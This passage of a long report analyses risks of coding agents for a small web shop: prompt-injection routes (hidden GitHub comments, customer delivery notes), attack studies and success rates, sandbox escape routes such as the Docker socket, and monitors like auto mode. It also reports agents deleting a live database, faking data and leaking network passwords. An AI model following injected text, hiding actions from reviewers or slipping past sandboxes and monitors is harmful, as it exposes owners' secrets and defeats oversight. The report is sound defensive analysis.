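| More changes repairable | 0.2 | 99.5% | 0.30 hours |
| Both improvements | 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.15 hours |

The agent would have to make a quarter as many harmful changes to get from 1.19 to 0.30 hours through better behaviour alone. The developer can't retrain the model to do that, but can move the production password off the laptop right away.

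Most of the average loss comes from a few sessions. With the original figures, about 82% of sessions have no harmful change, and about 1% include a 100-hour loss. That 1% accounts for 1.00 of the 1.19 hours lost per session on average. A developer who runs 20 sessions has an 82% chance of never seeing a loss this large and may well conclude that the agent is safe. Over 100 sessions, the chance of at least one is 63%.

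Suppose the agent also saves two hours of work per session. The shop then gains an average of 0.81 hours per session. But a 100-hour loss would come all at once, perhaps on a Saturday when customers are waiting for their orders. A large company might absorb that loss, while a small shop might lose customers for good. For a small shop, the analysis should therefore report the worst plausible loss separately from the average.

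### Steps that depend on each other

The 18% calculation treats failures at different steps as independent, but in the Gemini CLI case, a single false assumption made every later move harmful. Failed edits and retries without a reset can compound similarly.

Dependence affects how harmful changes cluster, but the expected number per session stays at 0.2 because averages add up whether or not events are related. If harmful changes always came in groups of ten, only 2% of sessions would have any, but those sessions would have ten each. The chance of some damage can't exceed 20% under any pattern of dependence, so 18% is close to the upper limit. The calculation is therefore more likely to understate the number of harmful changes in a bad session than the number of bad sessions.

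Repairs also depend on each other, so ten changes that build on one another can take much longer to repair than ten separate ones. A serious mistake can also destroy the means of repair. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared from his account along with the database, and so did Crane's recent backups. The repairable share is fixed in the table above, but in these cases the mistake itself reduced it.

The steps aren't equally risky either. An agent may spend 198 of its 200 steps on harmless reads and searches, then take two steps that each have a 10% chance of doing damage. The chance of at least one harmful change is 19%, nearly the same as before, but a person could remove the risk by checking only those two steps. A single percentage per step hides this difference, so it's better to estimate the risk of reads, repository edits and writes to live systems separately.

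Even separate runs can influence each other. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so counting them as 19 separate failures would exaggerate how many times something first went wrong. The settings file on the laptop can also carry a problem from one run to the next. If it still points to production next week, the new session starts with the same hazard, whichever model runs it.

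### How often it really happens

Incident reports are the best evidence of how a loss can happen, but they can't show how often it does. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, or how many people lost something and didn't report it. Dramatic losses attract readers, and people rarely write about a file they restored in two minutes. Fortune has covered two of the cases. It interviewed Grigorev (Fortune, 2026), and *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported the Replit deletion within days, along with the chief executive's response.

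Many other reports have no such independent confirmation. *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, a post on Cursor's user forum, describes the loss of a terabyte of work on Windows, and *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on a Google forum, describes a similar loss with Google's coding tool Antigravity. Incident databases can also add errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has an AI-generated summary that refers to "permanent data loss", but SaaStr recovered its data.

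Simulations and benchmarks record the total number of runs as well as the failures, so researchers can compare two models or two prompts under the same conditions. This makes the comparison between 0.0% and 17.1% useful, although neither figure predicts what will happen on a particular laptop. Researchers choose tasks that are likely to provoke failures, because a test without failures reveals little. The use that OpenAI monitored is closer to real work, but the company published neither the number of sessions nor the number of failures.

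It would help to know how often people make the same mistakes. Abdelwahab says human operators know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going. This is plausible, but he gives no error rates for either, and he writes for the company whose system accepted the deletion. Grigorev's case is a partial counterexample, because he mixed the two projects against the agent's advice, forgot the state file and let the destroy command run.

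A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and access, and would also account for speed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person makes a harmful change in 0.5% of commands and an agent in only 0.1%. If the person runs 100 commands a day and the agent 2,000, the expected number of harmful changes is 0.5 a day for the person and 2 for the agent. The agent would make four times as many harmful changes per day despite its lower error rate, although it may also get far more work done.

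The shop's early sessions are a weak guide to how often serious losses will occur. After 20 sessions without a serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as one session in seven, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred takes about 300 sessions without a serious loss, provided the sessions are independent and resemble future ones.

Smaller violations are more common, so they show sooner whether this agent tends to stay within its task. The developer can run the agent on a copy of the shop, with a test database and a cloud account that holds nothing of value, and compare all three before and after each session. Every unrequested change counts as a violation, even if it did no harm. A few dozen sessions could be enough. They won't show how much damage the worst mistake would do, but the developer can get a first estimate of that by timing how long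 it takes to rebuild the orders table from last night's backup.

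## Tracing how other people's text can steer the agent

An attacker can choose what an agent damages, whereas an agent's own mistakes affect whatever happens to be in the way. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who wants the shop's cloud key writes text that the agent will read while it works, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction and send them the key. The attacker doesn't need access to the laptop because the agent already has the same access as the developer.

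Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave an early systematic account of this problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in material that applications built on language models would retrieve. In one demonstration, a short instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article led a GPT-4 search application to look up a certain phrase, and the search result contained a second instruction. *SkillShield* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with ReAct prompting was also substantially vulnerable to this kind of attack on the InjecAgent benchmark.

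Other people's text can steer a coding agent because the agent's loop puts files, issue reports, web pages and command output into the same context as the developer's request, and all of it influences the next command. The harness usually marks which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and companies train their models to give the user priority, but neither measure is fully reliable.

People can manipulate a human contractor too, but companies recognise this as an attack and train their staff against it. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent is easier to manipulate, since anyone who can influence its inputs can try.

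### From the writer to the action

For each piece of outside text, the analyst has to find out who can write it, when the agent reads it and what the agent could do next. Suppose the agent finds 48,213 orders where the test expects one and sensibly prints a few rows before deleting anything. Each order includes a delivery note, which any customer can fill in. If one of the printed notes contains an instruction for coding agents, the harness adds it to the context with the rest of the row. A customer who has never seen the repository can thus send instructions to an agent that has the database password.

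| Text | Who can write it | When the agent reads it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue report about the failing test | Anyone with an account, if the repository is public | When the developer asks it to look at the report | It runs a command that the report presents as the fix |
| Test file in a proposed change | Any outside contributor | When it opens the file or sees the test's output | It adds a line to the build file, which the build server runs later |
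| Package documentation or error message | The package's authors, or someone who has taken over their account | When it looks up the package or the package fails | It installs another, malicious package |
| Web page about the error | Anyone | When it searches for the error message | It sends the settings file to an outside address |
| Description of an outside tool | Whoever runs the tool's server | Often at the start of the session, even if it never uses the tool | It passes customers' data to that tool |
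| Delivery note in an order | Any customer | When it prints rows of the orders table | It changes or deletes orders |

Instruction files and saved memories also belong on this list, since hostile text can persist in them. To check when the agent reads a delivery note, the developer can put a harmless but distinctive phrase in a test order's note, then search the saved context for it.

Once somebody has planted text on one of these routes, the chance that it does harm is

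$$P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{follow}).$$

Training mostly changes the chance that the model follows other people's text. The developer has more influence over what the agent reads and what its commands can do. Most published attack rates cover only whether the model follows text it has already read, so they don't measure the risk to a particular laptop.

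### Hidden instructions on GitHub

An agent may read text in an issue report that a person doesn't see. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, for example, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text and reviewed the likely cases by hand. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI, but only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

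That average is a poor measure of the risk to a prominent project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and four of them were in Google's Gemini CLI repository. Twenty-four attacks targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine attacks named that agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers had studied how the project used it.

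The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to steal the agent's secrets. One attack from July 2026 looked like an ordinary bug report about Gemini CLI. It contained hidden instructions, written as a maintenance order, for the project's agent to copy an access token to a place from which a later step might publish it.

Another attack is closer to the shop's situation. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent implement features that players requested through the bot. One player's request for a new command contained a hidden instruction to award that player a million points and disguise this from reviewers. The attack needed no password or access outside the project, so an agent with permission only to edit source code could have carried it out.

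Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks by replaying them against five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out all or part of eight (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 carried out none. Luna also followed none when the researchers removed the HTML comments first. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the researchers wrote their own agent prompts, so the results don't show how the real projects' agents would have behaved.

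Agents sometimes resisted the hidden text but failed to do the task, so an outsider who can't control an agent may still be able to stop it from doing its job. Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 16, although some of these refusals persisted after the hidden text was removed.

Removing all hidden text would also remove legitimate text, which makes up most of it. Two thirds of the 2,281 items came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance by marking an issue as taken. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead. They also found 47 such markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, so an agent that obeys one without checking its author could follow a forged one.

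The census leaves out attacks written in plain view and attacks in commit messages or code, so its count is a lower bound. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent searching old issues for a similar error can still read it.

### Hostile text, malicious code and borrowed agents

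In several of the best-known attacks involving coding agents, the attacker supplied a program rather than text meant to mislead a model, so a model that ignores hostile text would have made little difference. News reports still often describe any attack that involves a coding agent as prompt injection.

In July 2025, an intruder added malicious code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used a GitHub token with too many permissions, which was held in the extension's build system. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to users. RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code Extension*, a copy of Amazon's vulnerability record, says the code was meant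 to call the Q command-line agent. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* describes it as data-wiping code and puts the extension's installs at nearly one million. AWS says the intruder's code contained a syntax error that kept it from running.

A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, says the attack began with a pull request whose title contained shell commands, which an automated workflow ran. This resembles prompt injection, since the workflow treated an outsider's text as a command, but no model was involved at this stage. The attackers then stole a publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours. When installed, these versions ran a script that searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini,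 and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) adds that the script started the agents with an option that bypassed their protections.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports a different problem in Amazon Q, where opening a malicious project could automatically run commands in its configuration files. SC Media says this could expose cloud credentials and happened without the user's consent, whereas AWS says the user first had to trust the project when prompted. Both may be right in practice, since a developer who agrees to trust a project may not realise that this lets it run commands. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a fix on 12 May.

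AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes how hostile text could cause commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo` to run without confirmation. The developer had to have a chat session open and access a malicious file. A list of permitted commands could easily include all three, even though `find` has an option to delete files.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker supplies | What carries it out | Whether a model that ignores hostile text would help |
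|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text (the Gemini CLI report) | Text in material the agent reads | The agent, if the model follows the text | Yes |
| Malicious code (the Nx installation script, the crafted project) | A program or command | The package installer or the editor | No, the code runs without the model |
| Malware that borrows an agent (Amazon Q in 2025, Nx) | A program that sends the agent a request | The malware starts the agent, which then acts | Only a little, since the request arrives as if from the user |

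In the last row, malware on the laptop can send its request through the same channel as the developer. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to prefer its user's request to text in a file, but this request appears to come from the user, so the model can protect the developer only by refusing the task as harmful. Although the malware already has the developer's permissions by then, using the agent saves the malware's author from writing a search for every kind of secret.

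An agent can also install the malware itself, which combines two of these attacks. Text in an issue report leads the agent to install a package, and the package's code then runs without involving the model.

### What coding agents did in controlled tests

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted hostile text in repositories and gave coding agents ordinary requests. One of them was to run the tests, with the hostile text in a test file. These are the results for its baseline wording:

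| Agent and model | Attack succeeded (%) | Agent raised an alert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 10.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded over four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so the harness can matter as much as the model. Each figure comes from roughly 40 runs, so smaller differences may be chance. Vaguer requests didn't consistently make the attack more successful. The location of the text had more effect, since the attack on Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 31.0% of runs when the text was in a configuration file and the task was to prepare the environment.

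*CARI* (2026), which injects hostile text while an agent is working, also compared harnesses by moving the same attacks from mini-SWE-agent, the small shell-only harness, to commercial products. With GPT-5.4-mini, their success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code.

These averages combine attacks with very different success rates. In both products, attempts to add a login key for the attacker never succeeded, while attempts to install an untrusted package succeeded in 93.3% to 100% of cases. The attacks that lost most of their effect openly named sensitive commands or files. The products may have reacted to suspicious wording rather than to the danger, and *CARI* says these results can't show which. The strong models in Gadgil and colleagues' memory experiments showed a similar pattern.

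Studies also define success differently. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports two rates for the same attack. One counts code that imports the malicious package, and the other counts only code that also runs and calls it. For the shop, an import alone is an early warning, while code that also runs and calls the package is an incident.

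*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept any sign of it out of its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 2.51% in coding scenarios and 4.82% in those with other tools.

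The 2.5% rate here is compatible with the 51% rate in *Beyond the Payload* because competitors were trying out ideas, and every failed draft counted in the total. Unlike a stranger who writes a delivery note, they also saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could revise after each failure.

### Attackers who adapt

Early benchmarks used fixed attacks. AgentDojo (2024), for example, placed prewritten hostile instructions in the results of simulated tools and measured how often an agent followed them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks no longer succeeded against the newest models by mid-2025. A good score on a fixed benchmark now mainly shows that a model resists old attacks.

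An adaptive attacker rewrites the text based on how the target responds. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an evaluation of twelve defences against injection and related attacks. The majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller increase in a later comparison on the small model Qwen3-4B, where the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

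Automation makes such rewriting easy. *SkillJect* (2026) attacked agents through skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. On OpenClaw, another agent platform, a plainly worded attack failed with every model tested, but automatically refined versions worked.

A failed adaptive attack proves little if the attacking program was weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method against injection and tests it with a program that adapts its attacks. None of the attacks gave the program any signal to improve on, so the researchers don't count the failure as evidence of robustness and claim protection only against fixed attacks. An analyst should expect a vendor to be as careful and to disclose who attacked the product, how many attempts they had and what they could see.

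Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a much stronger attacker. Sixteen agents work in eight teams, share notes and compare their best results. Together they have up to 320 attempts at each of 100 simulated tasks. In one task, a user books a tutoring session, and the attackers must change the text of the booking confirmation to get the model to record a blood pressure reading. To pass, the model has to ignore an instruction that didn't come from its user, and it can't do this by recognising a dangerous action, because recording the reading is harmless.

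With Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, as the attacker, the results were as follows:

| Model under attack | Tasks that withstood 150 attempts (%) | Tasks that withstood all attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

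The last two and Kimi K3 are openly available models. The Gemini models ran without Google's usual filters, and none of the tasks involved a repository, so the figures don't predict how often a coding agent would fail. The results also depended heavily on which model attacked. When the older Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Argon withstood 150 attempts in every task.

### Reading an attack rate

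The formula for repeated mistakes, $1-(1-p)^n$, also applies to repeated attempts to steer the agent. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attempt counts only when the agent reads the text. If a customer places 100 orders, each with a different note, but the agent prints five rows, it reads at most five of the notes.

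The formula also helps compare rates measured per task with rates measured per attempt. Attacks succeeded against Argon in 34% of Kurakin and colleagues' tasks, and against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts in the competition. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 34% chance of at least one success in 320 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt. Argon's figure looks far worse only because it counts tasks instead of attempts. The tests were too different to show which model is safer.

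Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13 (35%). The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios than expected, probably in part because effort was uneven. An agent can therefore be easy to mislead on a particular task even if the average success rate of attempts is low.

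Attackers also learn from experience. The swarm beat Argon in 13 tasks within 150 attempts and in another 21 during the remaining 170 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 35% of tasks, but in 5% when the attackers could reuse methods that had worked on earlier tasks.

The greatest danger for the shop is an attacker who tests malicious text in advance. The attacker can't watch the developer's laptop, but can install the same agent on another machine and discard the drafts that fail. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded once against a Claude or GPT model in the competition, they worked again on the same model at least half the time. Half is a more realistic success rate for pretested text than 0.5%, provided the attacker can reproduce the situation closely. Testing would help less against an unusual private project than against a public one whose files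 and agent settings anyone can copy.

### Whether training can make injection rare enough

OpenAI has made the strongest case for training as a defence. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated attacks to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced a model trained to attack other models and said that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The technical paper of the same name, *GPT-Red* (2026), explains that the attacker improves through self-play and that OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. The defence might keep pace with new attacks if each generation of attackers trains the next generation of models.

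Outside evidence supports part of this. Someone who plants a single, unrehearsed text now has little chance against the best models. Four of the five models that Nakibly and Babo tested followed none of 43 real attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Even against their own swarm, the share of tasks in which every attempt failed rose from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon.

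Critics reply that this describes only the attacks people have tried so far. The progress that made Argon the best defender also made it the best attacker, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. They think this suggests a common weakness, and call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna, which followed eight of the 43 real attacks, belongs to the family that OpenAI calls highly robust, although it may not have had the same training as the larger models in that family. Small, fast models like Luna are a natural choice for reading every new issue.

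Some argue that only limits outside the model are enough. They are right about the cloud key, because no text can make an agent reveal a key it never receives. Training can only make the theft less likely, and an attacker needs to succeed only once to steal the key.

The game bot shows where this position fails. The player wanted a few extra lines in code the agent was supposed to write, and a sandbox can't distinguish wanted lines from unwanted ones in a file the agent is allowed to edit. In the shop, a similar request could lead the agent to add a discount code known only to the person who made the request. The model might refuse to write it, but if it doesn't, the person reviewing the change has to catch it before it reaches the website.

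The two sides therefore disagree less about the web shop than about agents in general. The shop can withhold the key and the production database from its agent. But an agent that answers customers' messages and issues refunds must read strangers' text and spend money, so its owner can't remove either without ending the job. That owner depends much more on the model's resistance to attacks. If the agent received a thousand messages a day and every one were an attack, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about one failure a day.

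## Choosing limits, approvals and ways to recover

An analyst should first remove the permissions that the task doesn't need, such as the web shop's cloud key and production password, and then isolate the agent so that its commands can't reach most of what remains. Approval prompts and checks on single actions come later, because they work only if a program, a model or a person recognises one bad action among hundreds of harmless ones. Logs and backups help only after something has gone wrong, but the developer has to set them up before the session.

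Much of the research starts in the middle of this order. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of security in vibe coding, where people describe software in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. It found that most defences rely on a model to make judgements, such as whether a piece of text is an instruction.

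### Taking permissions away

For the failing test, the developer can start the agent from a terminal that never loaded the cloud key, with a settings file that names an empty test database. Clearing the environment variable may not be enough, because cloud providers' programs often keep another copy of the key in the home folder. To check the setup, the developer can open the terminal the agent will use and try to list the shop's cloud storage and log in to the production database. Both attempts should fail. Checking from a different terminal proves little because it may load different variables.

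Some tasks, such as pushing a finished repair to GitHub, need a credential, but a separate program can hold it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this setup in the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers. Git logs in to a proxy outside the sandbox with a limited credential. The proxy checks that the push goes to the permitted branch, then adds the real token and forwards the request. The agent can still push bad code to that branch, but it can't copy the token and use it elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex provides secrets only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

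Hegelich and colleagues relay a report of an agent without such limits. In late 2026, a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. It ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

An agent may need a permission for only ten minutes of an afternoon-long session. It needs a login that can change the database while it converts the shop's prices from euros to cents, but not while it corrects the price labels on the website afterwards. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the reason for them ends.

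In one of the test tasks, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one Python file to another:

1. Someone writes a task contract beforehand. It lets the agent edit `api.py` and its tests, and allows it to request access to `serialization.py`.
2. The agent requests access. PORTICO compares the request with the contract and issues handles, which are references that work only for that file, that kind of access and that grant.
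3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The monitor runs the tests and they pass. It withdraws the handles and removes them from the tools it offers the model.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, the monitor refuses before anything happens.

The model can't keep a grant open or close it by writing that the subtask is unfinished or complete, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as the test runner or an authenticated person. In notation, let $V_t$ be the set of permissions the agent can use at step $t$. If the monitor has closed grant $\alpha$ by step $c$, then

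$$\alpha \notin V_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge c.$$

A later grant for the same file is a new permission with a new handle, so it doesn't make the old one valid again.

Santos-Grueiro ran the model Qwen3-Coder 30B on 68 prepared tasks, five times each. The fixed list in the table permitted the same tools for every task, and the ordinary sandbox limited files, network and processes regardless of the task.

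| Result | Full access | Fixed list | Ordinary sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken, tasks with forbidden material in reach (%) | 100 | 82 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule broken, tasks with hostile or misleading text (%) | 31 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Task completed, where most tasks need extra access (%) | 97 | 97 | 97 | 21 | 87 |

The zeros are partly built into the evaluation, because the same contract determined both what the monitor blocked and what counted as a violation. The last row is more informative, since narrow permissions alone stopped most of the work and temporary permission grants restored most of it.

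Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reuse the old permission, PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the other version always allowed it. The result was the same in six further cases where a model tried to change files, alter git data or contact an outside server. Because the agent was told to try, these tests show that the mechanism works but not how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission on its own.

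Closing grants can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In additional runs, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version that never closed a grant completed all 42. Some grants closed too early, some contracts had no way to reopen them, and sometimes the model didn't request access again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. If a contract permits too much, the monitor will also permit too much.

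A short-lived credential similarly limits access at the remote service. Jha and colleagues recommend that a separate service issue one for each operation, so that a leaked copy soon stops working. But a credential usually expires at a set time, whether or not the work is finished. A one-hour password still works for 50 minutes after a ten-minute migration, and may expire in the middle of a slow one. PORTICO ends a grant when the work ends, but it can't help if the agent has copied the database password into a file, because the database accepts the password without checking with the monitor. For the price migration, the developer can create a temporary database account and delete it as soon as the new prices pass a check, then try the old login to confirm that the deletion worked.

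### Isolating files, processes and the network

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts a process and everything it starts, so limits on a shell also apply to a Python script that the shell runs. Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap for this on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on macOS.

Limiting only file access leaves the network open. The agent can't change the home folder, but it can send the shop's source code to any address or log in to the production database with a password it finds in the project.

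If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent can't send anything during the session, but it can add a line to the shell's startup file. The next terminal the developer opens runs that line outside the sandbox, with full network access.

Even with both limits, the agent may be able to ask a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Docker, for instance, takes requests through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine that doesn't use the network. Any program that can write to that socket can usually start a container with access to the whole disk. According to Anthropic, the filter that blocks such sockets in Claude Code's Linux sandbox is optional.

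The developer also has to know which parts of the product the sandbox covers. Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but that Claude Code's file tools, hooks and outside tools connected through MCP still run directly on the laptop. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too, but the agent can still reach anything the developer puts inside. OpenAI warns that if the developer has turned off Codex's inner sandbox, a malicious project could steal even Codex's login from a container.

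A developer can give Codex network access to a list of permitted domains. Codex still blocks a listed domain if it resolves to a private address. This protects the company's internal services, but a test database on the laptop needs its own exception. The agent can still leak data through a permitted site that accepts uploads. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own staff, with a list of expected destinations and approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also makes the `.git` folder read-only, so the agent can't plant a hook or rewrite the project's history there.

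Sandboxing saves people some work because they have fewer actions to approve. Anthropic says it reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use, but doesn't give the number of sessions or the method. The figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks sandboxing stopped. Sandboxes also take work to configure, because each new tool or website may need an exception.

Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox without involving the model, so the sandbox is easy to test. The analyst can write a short script that tries to change a file in the home folder, read a dummy key, connect to the production address and contact Docker. Each attempt should fail, and the shop's own tests should still run. Reads need particular attention because a sandbox that blocks writes outside the project may still allow reads there. The analyst should also ask the agent to fetch the dummy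 key with its file tool, in case that tool bypasses the sandbox.

Once a sandbox allows a connection, it can't limit what the agent does with a valid password. Jha and colleagues list this among the gaps in current defences, and it is the reason to remove the production password before building a sandbox around the agent.

### Checking each action

Some actions still have to cross the boundary, and software can check them one at a time. Hegelich and colleagues compared several ways to do this on 132 attacks and 120 harmless tool calls. Rules that looked for suspicious text blocked 43.9% of the attacks. Their own monitor, which checks details such as the actual file path and network address, blocked 93.9% before they adjusted it to the cases it had missed. Neither the rules nor the monitor refused a harmless call. A small language model acting as judge blocked every attack but also refused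 98.3% of the harmless calls. It typically took 142 milliseconds per decision, about 4,500 times as long as the monitor.

The judge was a model small enough to run on a laptop, so the comparison is weak evidence about the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex the following month. In both, a second model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise interrupt the user to ask for approval.

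Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

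In Codex, a second model reviews an action only when it needs approval, typically because it would leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have asked the user 720 times.

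The companies have published these results for dangerous actions, some of them in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). All are self-reported, although Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied one set of attacks.

| Check | Dangerous actions in the test | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 83 |
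| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3 |
| Claude Code auto mode, later test | Commands planted in 1,053 test sessions | 89 |
| Claude Code auto mode, later test | Apollo's attacks, some of which Anthropic had used to improve the check | 93 |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overreach | 90.3 |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections that ran remote code or leaked data | 99.3 |
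| Codex Auto-review | The same, plus deletion and tampering | 90.2 |

The 83% figure is closest to the shop's situation because the actions were real and no attacker was involved. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The developer can help by saying exactly what the agent may delete. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

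Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence for the check, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, when only 0.09% succeeded. Auto-review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

An analyst can test a product's check on a copy of the shop by running a few days of ordinary tasks, to measure how often it refuses harmless work, and some known bad commands, to see which ones it misses. At least one of the bad commands should be inside a script that the agent wrote several steps earlier.

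### Keeping outside text from choosing the action

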